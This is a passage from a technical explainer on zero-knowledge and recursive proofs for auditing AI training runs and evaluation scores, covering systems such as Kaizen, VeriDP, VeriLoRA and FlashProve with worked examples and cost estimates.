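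The position p matters for claims about data. A step function that checked only Merkle paths would let a developer train on one document a million times, or skip every document in French. To prevent this, the step function F computes which documents come next from a seed and p. With six documents, batches of two, and a seed that gives the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5, the next batch when p is 2 must be documents 6 and 3. F accepts Merkle paths for those two leaves and no others, then sets p to 4. After three updates p is 6, and the proof shows that the developer used every document exactly once. F cannot store the order of a billion documents, but it can calculate the document number for any position with a keyed permutation, which works much like a cipher.

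The seed also determines the starting weights and any random numbers the training method uses. Fixing it in the state stops the developer from changing it during the run, although the developer might have tried many seeds beforehand. The rest of the recipe, such as the architecture and the learning rate (the step size) at each update, can be part of F. If the developer wants to keep the recipe secret, the state can carry a commitment to it, which every step copies unchanged.

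### What one update proves

Given this state, F does the following:

```
Secret inputs: weights W, averages M, a batch with its Merkle paths

1. check that W and M match C_W and C_M
2. check that the batch is the one s and p call for, and that it belongs under R
3. run the forward pass and calculate the error
4. run the backward pass to get the gradients
5. apply the optimizer to get new weights W' and averages M'
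6. output t + 1, commitments to W' and M', the same R and s,
   p + batch size, and k + the cost of this update
```

Most of the work in steps 3 and 4 is matrix multiplication. One layer of the network multiplies a matrix of inputs X by its weights W to get Y = X·W. In the backward pass, the layer receives G, the gradient of the error with respect to Y, and needs two more products of the same size. Xᵀ·G gives the gradient for the layer's weights, and G·Wᵀ goes to the layer below. (The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped.) The backward pass therefore takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Sumcheck can prove all three products the same way. The backward pass also reuses X, so the prover must store X until then, and the proof has to show that both passes used the same X.

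The optimizer needs different tools because it uses division and square roots. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps averages of the gradient and its square for each weight, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Division in a finite field doesn't give the ordinary quotient. In the field with 97 elements, 7 divided by 2 is 52, because 2·52 is 104, which wraps around to 7. The prover therefore supplies the rounded answers, and F checks them with multiplication and comparisons for every weight at every update. To show that n divided by d is q, the prover gives a remainder r such that n = q·d + r and r lies between 0 and d − 1. To show that the rounded-down square root of v is u, the prover shows that u² ≤ v < (u + 1)².

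Steps 1 and 6 also take a lot of computation, because ordinary training changes every weight. After each update, the developer must commit to the whole model again and prove that the weights it used match the previous commitment. Encoding a hash of 10 million weights as equations thousands of times can take more computation than proving the training arithmetic, so the way a system handles its commitments greatly affects its speed.

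### Carrying a compute limit

If every update takes the same number of operations, the auditor does not need a counter for them. The IVC proof already includes the number of updates, t, which the auditor can multiply by the operations per update. The counter k is useful when the number of operations varies, for instance because the developer trains on short texts first and long ones later. F then calculates the number of operations in each update from the sizes of its matrices, adds it to k, and stops if k would exceed a limit L.

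If L is 10²⁵ and each update takes 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, as in the million-step version of the Llama run, the counter stays under the limit for 263,157 updates, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof for the next one. If the developer wants to keep the exact total secret, the state can hold a commitment to k, so the auditor learns only that the total is below L.

The designer has to stop the counter from wrapping around. A count of 10²⁵ needs 84 bits, but some fast proof systems use 31-bit fields, in which a plain counter would return to zero after about two billion operations. Splitting the count across several field elements and checking the size of each prevents this. The counter covers only work inside the chain, so it leaves out computation the developer did elsewhere, such as trial runs and generating synthetic data.

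Counters can also enforce quotas on training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way, with quotas that restart on each pass through the dataset. A developer could use a quota to prove that no more than a tenth of its batches came from a certain publisher, without showing the auditor any of the batches.

### The first chain for a deep network

Research on this kind of proof started with *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), which defined the zero-knowledge proof of training and tested a protocol on logistic regression, a single-layer model, using 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, the first system to chain such proofs for a deep network. With Kaizen, the developer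 does not have to fix the number of updates in advance and can stop training when the model stops improving.

Kaizen uses a GKR-style proof for each update. GKR is a protocol that applies sumcheck one layer at a time. The designer writes the update as layers of additions and multiplications, where each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The prover starts with a claim about the output layer, which contains the new weights. Sumcheck reduces this to a claim about the previous layer, and so on until only a claim about the inputs is left. The prover has committed to these inputs, which include the old weights and the batch. The prover does not need to commit to the results of the layers in between, which saves much of the work.

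The next step in the chain has to verify this proof. The sumcheck rounds take little work to check, but every GKR proof ends with claims of the form "the polynomial behind this commitment has the value 5 at the point x", which are slow to check inside a circuit. Kaizen postpones these checks by using polynomial commitments that let the prover merge the claims.

In the simplest case, two committed polynomials P and Q are supposed to have the values 5 and 8 at the same point x. After receiving a random challenge r, the prover replaces both claims with the single claim that P + r·Q has the value 5 + 8r at x. If P(x) is really 6, the merged claim is almost certainly false, because at most one value of r makes it true. When the two claims concern different points, another sumcheck can first move them to a common point. The chain carries one merged claim forward to the end, as in Halo.

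Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a 10-million-weight version of the image classifier VGG-11. In their February 2024 preprint, proving one update on a batch of 16 images took 22 minutes. Generic recursive proofs would have taken 43 times as long, or about 16 hours, with at least 224 times the prover memory overhead.

Other sources give a shorter time for the same test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts Kaizen at about 15 minutes per update on VGG-11, and the figure quoted from the published version of the Kaizen paper is 882 seconds, or 14.7 minutes. Since these two agree, the 22 minutes probably comes from an earlier implementation. The preprint's comparisons with generic recursion go with the 22-minute figure, so they can't be combined with the 882 seconds.

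Both times are long for a small network. One pass through 50,000 images in batches of 16 requires 3,125 updates. Proving them would take 48 days at the preprint's speed or 32 days at the published speed, and training usually takes many passes. Kaizen still showed that a chain can cover every weight of a deep network, with a final proof that an auditor can check in about a tenth of a second however long the run was.

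### Recurrent networks and merging in a tree

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extends chained proofs to recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. The network keeps a hidden state, which it updates at every token with the same weights. To train the network, the developer runs it over the whole text and then runs the backward pass from the last token to the first, a method called backpropagation through time. For example, suppose the hidden state starts at 1 and the network multiplies it by a weight w at each token. After three tokens the state is w³, and its gradient with respect to w is 3w², the sum of a contribution of w² from each of the three uses of the weight. A proof of one training update must therefore show that each hidden state follows from the previous one and that the developer added up the contributions from every position.

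SUMMER also handles functions such as tanh and softmax with LogUp, a lookup method based on an identity between fractions. Suppose the permitted values in a table are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a computation used the values 1, 3 and 1. Then, for every X:

```
1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1)  =  2/(X+1) + 1/(X+3)
```

The left side has one term for each value used, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the computation used that entry. If the computation had used 5, which is not in the table, the left side would include 1/(X+5), which no combination of table entries can match. The prover commits to the counts, and the verifier tests the identity at a random X. Both sides are sums, so the prover can prove them with sumcheck.

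Kaizen extends a single chain, while SUMMER uses Merkle trees to fold together the commitments and proofs from separate updates. On a character-level network with 12 million weights, SUMMER's prover took 70.1 seconds per update. Li and Fan found that this was 8.5 times faster than an IVC baseline, which implies about 10 minutes per update for the baseline, and that SUMMER used 11.6 times less memory.

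The gap between SUMMER's 70 seconds and Kaizen's 22 minutes does not establish that SUMMER is 19 times faster. VGG-11 slides small filters over an image and uses each filter weight at many positions, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much arithmetic an update requires. The comparison with the IVC baseline is better evidence, and it suggests that the way a system combines its proofs still matters at this scale.

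### Proving that training protected privacy

An auditor may care less about the whole calculation than about one property of it, such as differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example can influence the finished model much. To provide this guarantee, the developer calculates a separate gradient for each example, clips (shortens) any gradient longer than a bound C, averages the results, and adds random noise. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it with C = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The noise makes the model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to leave it out, and an outsider cannot easily detect the omission from the finished model.

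Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, built an IVC step function for this kind of training. At each update the prover shows that every example has a valid Merkle path to the dataset's root, and that it calculated, clipped and averaged the gradients correctly. F then generates the noise itself from a seed. It turns the seed into two uniform random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and converts them into a sample from a bell curve with the Box–Muller formula:

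```
noise = σ·C·√(−2·ln U₁)·cos(2π·U₂)
```

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. The seed for each update comes from a secret number that the prover committed to before training, combined with a hash of values that include the update number, the batch number and the dataset's root. Each update therefore has only one permitted noise value, so the prover cannot keep rerunning an update to get smaller noise.

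An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, put the whole training run into a single circuit, so its proof and the auditor's work grew with the number of updates. Liang and colleagues say such proofs can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. In VeriDP, the proof stays at 3 to 4 kilobytes and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (November 2026), reports that VeriDP needs 0.34 to 8.5 seconds of proving per training example on one processor core, for models of up to 11.2 million weights, and that memory is the main limit.

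VeriDP has a flaw for auditing a secret model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that the proof reveals nothing about the model's parameters, but their protocol makes the previous weights a public input to every update. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret would have to replace them with commitments, as in the state above, and prove at every update that the weights match those commitments. The published timings may not include that work.

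### Fast steps without a chain

Some systems prove updates much faster but without recursion. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved an update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, on a batch of 64 images, in less than a second on a GPU. An earlier version, announced in July 2023 (IACR, 2023), took less than a minute per update for a network with 200 million weights.

Part of the speed comes from how zkDL treats ReLU, a function between layers that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the prover supplies two extra values for each input z: its absolute value a, and a sign s that is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The forward and backward passes then follow from simple products:

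```
z      = a·(2s − 1)
output = a·s
gradient passed back = gradient received · s
```

If z is −3, then a is 3 and s is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are both 0. The prover also has to show that s is 0 or 1 and that a is not negative. The verifier can check the three equations together by multiplying the second by a random number r and the third by r², then adding all three.

The prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, so its proof doesn't have to follow the order of the network. A matrix multiplication from layer 2 of the first update and one from layer 7 of the tenth have the same form. zkDL stacks N such multiplications and proves them together with one sumcheck, which needs only about log₂N extra rounds. This suits GPUs, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once.

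For a long run, stacking has the same memory problem as a single large SNARK. The commitments also grow, but only with the square root of the amount of data, so a run 100 times longer has commitments about ten times larger. A developer could limit the memory by making one proof per thousand updates. For an audit by a single institute, this may be better than a slower proof that covers the whole run.

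The largest models for which anyone has proved training updates are fine-tuned language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of models with 3 to 13 billion weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. A frozen matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 8 together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The developer can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment, but each forward and backward pass still runs through the whole model.

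Liao and colleagues tested updates that each used a single text. On one A100 GPU, proving an update took 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model, and producing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The system used 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, but it could run on an 80-gigabyte chip because it processed one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving an update takes about a thousand times as long as performing it.

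After T updates, VeriLoRA outputs a set of proofs and does not compress them into one. Proving 1,000 updates of OPT-13B, the slowest model, would take about nine days. The auditor would then download about 233 gigabytes of commitments and need about an hour to check the proofs. The proofs cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but not the choice of batch, which the protocol makes before those phases. To support a claim about data, VeriLoRA would also need the seed, position and Merkle checks described above.

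Akgül and colleagues claim to have built nearly all of this for LoRA. Their system, VFT, proves the choice of batch, the AdamW update and the data quotas, and folds the proofs for separate updates into a single certificate. As described, it is the most complete step function for a language model so far. They report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported. Without the size, these times are a poor measure of the system's speed, and VFT is weaker evidence than VeriLoRA.

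| System | What the developer trained | Proving time | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (preprint) | image network, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per update | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 103 ms |
| SUMMER | recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 seconds per update | 165 kB for the whole run | 20 ms |
| VeriDP | networks of up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example | 3–4 kB for the whole run | 2–5 ms |
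| VeriLoRA | small adapters on models of 3–13 billion weights | 278–803 seconds per update, with commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments per update, plus proofs | 1.9–3.7 seconds per update |
| VFT | adapters on a model of unreported size | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update | 4–6 MB for the whole run | under 200 ms |

Among the systems that chain proofs across a whole training run, those that report network size have handled about 10 million weights. In the model with 13 billion weights, nearly all the weights were frozen, and each proof covered a single update.

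### What frontier training adds

None of the systems that Xia and colleagues list has proved the training of a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from random weights to finished model. Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass at that scale impractical with current techniques, and their system avoids it by proving only how the finished model performs. Proofs of LoRA fine-tuning also give little idea of how much computation a proof of full pre-training would take, because pre-training changes all the weights. The developer cannot reuse a commitment to frozen weights, and the proof must cover a gradient and an optimizer update for every weight in the model. A pre-training batch also contains thousands of texts, whereas VeriLoRA's contained one.

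Many frontier models use a mixture of experts, which no tested training proof covers. Each layer has many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, a proof with a fixed set of equations would have to run all 64 and discard 62 results, making this part of the proof 32 times larger. To prove only the two experts that the model used, F must show that the router scored them highest and that each token went to the right experts and came back to the right place. Lookups and sorting arguments can do this in principle. The backward pass has to follow the same routes in reverse.

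Reinforcement learning changes the structure of the chain more deeply because the model produces training data during the run. It writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can put the prompts under a Merkle root at the start, but not the answers, which don't exist yet. The proof of F would have to show that the current weights produced each answer, token by token, with random choices that came from the seed, and that the score and the update were computed correctly. If the score depends on running code or searching the web, the proof has to cover those programs too, or the auditor has to trust their output.

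The closest work to this is *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi et al., 2026), which proves the scores of reward models, the models that rate answers during reinforcement learning. For reward models of 1 to 8 billion weights, a proof took between 49.8 and 206.1 seconds. It covers the reward model's forward pass, but not the writing of the answer or the update that follows. At 49.8 seconds per proof, one prover would need about 14 hours to prove the scores of 1,024 answers for a single update. The proof also uses a whole-number version of the reward model, which disagreed with the original about which of two answers was better in up to 6.5% of cases. Over a long run, such differences could lead to a different trained model.

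The tests also used little hardware: VeriDP ran on one processor core, VeriLoRA on one GPU, and VFT on two to four. In a frontier run, thousands of chips each hold a slice of the weights and process part of the batch, then add their gradients together. How the developer divides this work doesn't change the update equations, apart from rounding that depends on the order of the additions. But no single machine has all the secret inputs, so each group of chips would have to commit to its slice and prove its own share of the gradient. Further proofs would have to show that the shares add up to the gradient the optimizer used. Proof-carrying data could link these proofs, but nobody has tested it on training at this scale.

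When a chip fails or the error suddenly jumps in a large run, developers go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, sometimes skipping a batch that caused trouble. IVC allows the restart because the proof for the earlier checkpoint is still valid and the developer can extend it again. But if F enforces a strict data order, the developer cannot skip the bad batch, so F needs a rule for exceptions and the state needs a count of how often the developer used it. The final counter does not include operations from the abandoned part of the run.

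## Proving an evaluation score of hidden weights

Proving an evaluation score takes much less computation than proving a training run, because a finished model's weights stay fixed during testing. The developer commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for every test item, whereas training needs a new commitment after every update. The proof also doesn't have to cover gradients or an optimizer, and the number of forward passes depends on the size of the test, not the length of training.

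Running a test of 10,000 items, each 1,024 tokens long, on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the model was trained in a million updates, each update took 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than four times as many as the whole test.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed such proofs because outsiders had to take developers' benchmark results at face value. The developer proves a private model's output on each item of a dataset, then packages the proofs into an attestation that fixed weights reach a stated score or fairness measure. The method uses ezkl, a toolkit that turns a neural network into equations for a SNARK. Early tools of this kind suited only small models. According to *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026), ezkl begins to struggle at about a million weights.

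### Committing before the test

A valid proof of a score is worth little if the developer knew the questions when it chose the weights. Liang and colleagues deal with this in zkLLMPoT, whose name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. Despite the name, it proves an evaluation claim, and the proof does not cover how the developer arrived at the weights. The order of events, known as commit-then-challenge, is as follows:

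1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer turns the architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed system of equations, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test items and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the items and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and confirms that the score is in the accepted range.

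If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, the developer can see the questions, train a copy of the model on the answers, commit to the copy and prove a perfect score. To support a safety claim, it could instead train a copy to refuse exactly the 1,000 harmful requests on the list. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the proven statement is true. The committed weights do get that score, but they belong to a model that the developer prepared for the test.

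Public benchmarks have the same weakness even when the developer commits first, because the developer may have had the questions for years. The auditor needs new questions, or a random selection from a pool too large to memorize. Random selection adds some sampling error. If a model would answer 83% of a very large pool correctly, then 95% of the time its score on 1,000 random questions will be within about 2.3 percentage points of 83%. With 10,000 questions, the margin falls to about 0.7 points.

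A third party who reads the proof later might suspect that the auditor leaked the questions. To avoid relying on anyone's choice, the items can be selected using a random number that becomes public only after the commitment, such as the result of the next day's lottery. A hash of the commitment, an approach borrowed from the Fiat–Shamir transform, would also select items without anyone choosing them, but the developer could keep changing the random string in the commitment until the hash selected easy items. Suppose the pool has 10,000 items, the model gets 83% of them right, and the hash selects 100. In a million tries, the developer can expect to find about two selections on which the model scores 98% or more. Each try takes little more than one hash, because the developer already knows which items the model gets right.

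The default scoring rule in zkLLMPoT is the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.25, it is 1.39. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical papers lowered the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from 27% to 37%, a difference that an auditor could easily detect. By changing only the last part of the equations, the auditor can instead ask for the gap in loss between texts about two groups of people, the loss on one document that the model may have memorized, or a score on a set of requests that the model should refuse.

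Liang and colleagues report that, on one A100 GPU, a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The developer must also make the commitment once per model, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. Across all the models, it takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, so at the same rate a model with 400 billion weights would need 14 to 16 hours.

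Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing each kind of operation separately, then adding up the times according to how many such operations each model contains. The inputs were synthetic matrices of the right dimensions, so no actual model answered a question in these tests. For functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, they interpolated between measured sizes, and they fitted a curve to estimate some of the work of opening commitments. The totals leave out any extra time and memory needed to join the parts into one proof. They also had the GPU to themselves, and the same operations ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared it.

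### FlashProve

A month later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reported complete proofs for a much larger model. It presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, so others can repeat the test.

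Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture of experts. 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that each of its expert layers has 128 experts, from which a router picks one, plus a shared expert that always runs. FlashProve's equations cover the experts that ran and the router's choice, so the prover need not process the other 127. The proof hides the weights, all intermediate results and which expert the router chose, but not the architecture.

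The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this preparation is enough for about 16 million requests and that an auditor downloads 6.5 megabytes of it. The weights take up 232 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashProve keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and passes them through the GPU in segments, so one H100 is enough.

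The developer first generates the model's answer, then proves it. Generating the answer takes one forward pass per token, since each token depends on the ones before it. Once the answer exists, a single pass over the whole text gives the model's prediction at every position, and the prover can compare each prediction with the token that follows. FlashProve therefore takes about as much time to prove a long answer as a short one, provided the prompt and answer together fill the same window. In the main test, each proof confirmed only that the first token after the prompt was the one the model scored highest. Checking every token of the replies did not measurably increase proving time.

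A proof for one window of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds. Proving 24 requests together takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each, partly because the whole batch shares the data needed to check the weights against the commitment. This gives the headline rate of 110 tokens per second, which counts every token in the window, including the prompt. 孙 gives a rate of 39.1 per second, counting only the reply tokens that the proofs checked. Larger batches add little speed. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens per second for batches of 64 but warns that they are unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

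Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. The system limits the prompt and answer to a combined 1,024 tokens.

The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a standard program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time for batches of 24, and about 94 times as much when vLLM was under its heaviest load. The comparison covers only the stage in which vLLM processes the input, which uses much less GPU time per token than generating output, so the ratio would probably be lower for a test with long written answers.

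Until recently the overhead was far worse. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model. VerInf, an earlier open-source system, also produced a proof for Maverick. 孙 reports that it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and that the 93.6-gigabyte proof took another 17.7 hours to check. The two systems' times can't be compared directly because the hardware and exact tasks differ, but hardware has little to do with the proof being about 5,000 times smaller now. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said in a talk described in *AViD Workshop 2026* that real-time proofs for frontier models were becoming plausible in the coming years.

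### Which version of the model the proof covers

FlashProve proves arithmetic on whole numbers. The team started from a public version of Maverick that a third party had quantized, or compressed, to 4 bits per weight, and converted it into a model that computes with integers. The proof is exact for this integer model but does not cover the original model or the 8-bit floating-point version in the speed comparison. 孙 lists such differences in arithmetic among the system's limitations.

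The original model and its rounded version can give different answers. If the original gives two tokens scores of 7.31 and 7.30, rounding may reverse their order, and one changed token near the start of a long answer can alter everything after it. Coarser rounding makes this more likely. Wang's NANOZK system uses 16-bit tables for functions such as softmax. In three models, the largest with 1.1 billion weights, Wang found no change to two decimal places in how well they predicted text. That result is encouraging for 16-bit tables but does not apply to 4-bit weights.

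An auditor can handle this problem more easily for a score than for a training run. The developer can make its claim about the integer model, so that the proof matches the claim exactly. If the developer serves another version to the public, the auditor can send some of the same items to the public service and compare the results. If the integer model got 830 of 1,000 items right and the served model got 834, few decisions would depend on the difference. In a training run, small differences feed into every later update, and no comparison at the end would show whether the run followed the declared procedure.

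If the developer simply serves the integer model, it avoids the mismatch altogether, at the price of whatever quality the compression loses.

### Ten thousand test items

At the published speeds, proving a test of 10,000 items that each fill FlashProve's window takes little hardware:

```
proving    10,000 × 1,024 tokens ÷ 110 tokens/s  ≈  93,000 s   ≈  26 GPU-hours
proofs     10,000 × 18.78 MB                     ≈  188 GB
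checking   10,000 × 17 s                         =  170,000 s  ≈  47 hours
```

Eight GPUs would finish the proofs in a little over three hours. The cost of computing them is no obstacle for a frontier developer, so the auditor bears more of the burden.

The auditor would need 47 hours to check the proofs one at a time. Pogorelec reports that each check takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and only 21 seconds with one, so the extra threads are nearly idle. An auditor who checked 24 proofs at once, one per thread, would finish in about two and a half hours if the checks did not slow each other down. With 1,000 items instead of 10,000, the download would shrink to 19 gigabytes and this parallel checking would take about 15 minutes.

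FlashProve makes a separate proof for every request and does not merge the proofs. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, describes each proof as combining about 2,000 sumchecks with commitments based on the BLAKE2 hash function. Neither this account nor Razzaq's includes a recursive step. A single institute can manage without recursion, but merging proofs would help if hundreds of customers and foreign regulators wanted to check the same score.

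### One proof for the whole test

With IVC, the developer could carry a running score from item to item and publish only the last proof. The state needs four entries:

```
i      number of items graded so far
C_W    commitment to the weights
R      Merkle root of the test items and their correct answers
k      number of correct answers so far
```

At each step, the step function F does the following:

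```
1. check that the next item and its correct answer are leaf i + 1 under R
2. check a proof that the weights behind C_W give answer a on this item
3. if a is correct, add 1 to k
4. output i + 1, the same C_W and R, and the new k
```

The chain starts with i and k at zero. If the last state has i = 10,000 and k = 8,300, the auditor knows that the committed model scored 83%. The developer cannot skip a hard item or count an easy one twice, because i determines which leaf comes next. It also cannot switch models halfway, since C_W never changes. The developer can also merge proofs in a tree. For example, one machine might prove 4,100 correct answers among items 1 to 5,000 and another 4,200 among the rest.

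A merged proof also reveals less than separate proofs, which show the auditor every answer. In a merged proof the answers can be secret inputs, so the auditor learns only the total. This would suit a test of whether a model can give instructions for a chemical weapon, where the answers may be dangerous.

The difficulty is step 2. In training, the recursion overhead is tiny compared with the work of proving an update. Here, F has to contain FlashProve's verifier, which is large because it must read and hash nearly 19 megabytes, or about 293,000 blocks of 64 bytes. Hashing one block with BLAKE2 takes roughly 20,000 constraints, so the hashing alone takes about 6 billion constraints. On the 16-core server where Kothapalli and colleagues tested Nova, folding a million constraints took about a second. At that rate, each item would take 1.6 hours and the whole test nearly two years of server time.

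Most of this work comes from the choice of hash function. Poseidon, which is designed for use in proofs, takes about 250 constraints for the same amount of data. Using it would reduce the hashing to about 73 million constraints, or 73 seconds, per item. The whole test would take about 200 server-hours, which 50 servers could finish in about four hours. These are rough estimates that leave out the sumchecks. Poseidon also runs more slowly than BLAKE2 on ordinary chips, so FlashProve's own proofs would take longer to make. If the developer used Nova for the merging, the final proof would also depend on elliptic curves, whereas FlashProve relies only on hash functions. Razzaq notes that Anthropic expects hash functions to withstand quantum computers.

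The developer could avoid the large verifier by folding the equations of the forward pass directly. Nova's recursion overhead is only about 10,000 constraints, but a forward pass over a window of 1,024 tokens with 17 billion active weights requires about 1.7 × 10¹³ multiplications. At one constraint per multiplication, folding a single item would take about 200 days at Nova's speed. FlashProve is fast because sumcheck proves a matrix multiplication without a separate constraint for every product. A practical design would use sumcheck for the arithmetic and a smaller verifier for the merging.

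### Merging proofs within a single answer

Some systems already merge proofs, but they merge proofs for the parts of one answer rather than for many test items. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) compiles a model into simple operations called basic blocks, each with its own specialized proof method. It then combines the many small proofs using an accumulation scheme called Mira, which adds them together with random multipliers, much as Nova folds equations.

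The original Mira merges new proofs one at a time, in a chain. Chen and colleagues changed it to merge any two accumulators, which lets it combine proofs in a tree. This reduced proving time by up to six times in their tests. They also report complete proofs, on a single server, for every model in the edge category of MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests that includes image classifiers and language models. Unlike FlashProve, ZKTorch requires a trusted setup.

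*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) goes further by using full recursion. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, is an integer version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. It cuts each large matrix into small segments, proves the segments separately and merges the proofs in a binary tree, first within a matrix, then within a layer and then across the whole model. The final proof is the same size however large the model is, and the system needs no trusted setup.

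ZK-DeepSeek also has a shortcut for checking the product of an input matrix X and a weight matrix W. It combines the entries of each matrix using powers of a random number z, which reduces the whole multiplication to one equation. If X is 1,024 × 4,096 and W is 4,096 × 4,096, direct checking takes about 17 billion multiplications. With the shortcut, the number of constraints is proportional to the number of entries in X and W, about 21 million. Most of these concern W, and Wang proposes proving that part once and reusing the proof for later questions.

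Reusing the proof is risky if it fixes z. The developer would then know z before producing its next answer and could search for a wrong output that satisfies the equation, as it could with any challenge learned too early. An auditor would therefore want to see how the system draws z for each question.

Wang implemented the framework's components and measured its proving time, proof size and checking time. For the full model, Wang says only that the framework is "capable of supporting" 671 billion weights. This is a projection from the design and does not show that anyone has proved a complete answer from DeepSeek-V3. FlashProve's test on Maverick is stronger evidence that proofs can reach this scale, though it does not use recursion.

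NANOZK makes a separate proof for each layer and does not merge them. Each proof contains hashes of the layer's input and output, and the auditor checks that each layer's output hash matches the next layer's input hash. For the 12 layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, the proofs total 83 kilobytes and take 8.6 minutes to make one after another, including setup. Proving a layer took about six seconds whether it was 64 or 768 numbers wide. The paper predicts the same constant time for larger models. But the proofs stay the same size because each circuit has a fixed number of rows, which wider layers gradually fill. A frontier model's layers would need more rows, and a larger circuit takes longer to prove.

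### Secret questions

Zero knowledge hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer still has to see the test questions because it runs the model on them. This does no harm in the first test, since the commitment already fixes the weights. Even seeing the correct answers would not help the developer if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because the weights and questions together determine its output.

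The developer can later train its next model on the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for every model it tests. Having experts write questions on biology or hacking could easily cost more than the 26 GPU-hours of proving. Holding some questions back doesn't help for long, because the developer sees each one the first time the auditor uses it.

The parties can at least hide the items from everyone else by making them secret inputs under a published Merkle root. Outsiders can then check the score without learning the questions, but they have to trust the auditor's judgment that the questions were good. Hiding the items from the developer too would require a different method, such as running the model on encrypted questions or on hardware the developer does not control.

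### Sampled answers

In everyday use, most models choose each token at random according to the probabilities they calculate, so the same question can get different answers. A dishonest developer could also cheat by running the model several times and proving only the best attempt. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. On a test for a dangerous capability, the developer would instead prove a failed attempt.

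The auditor can prevent this by sending a random seed with the items. F then calculates a random number from the seed, the item number and the position of the token, so only one token is permitted at each position. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to token A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. A random number below 0.5 selects A, one from 0.5 to 0.8 selects B, and anything higher selects C. If the number is 0.62, the next token has to be B.

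FlashProve's published test covers only selecting the highest-scoring token. For sampling, the proof would also need the exact probabilities of all the tokens and their running total. The sampling rule has to specify the rounding too, because chips that round differently could select different tokens from the same random number. Integer arithmetic gives the same result on every chip. The auditor should also fix the other settings in advance, including the instructions that come before each question, since a model told to refuse everything will do badly on any test of ability.

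### Graders that are models

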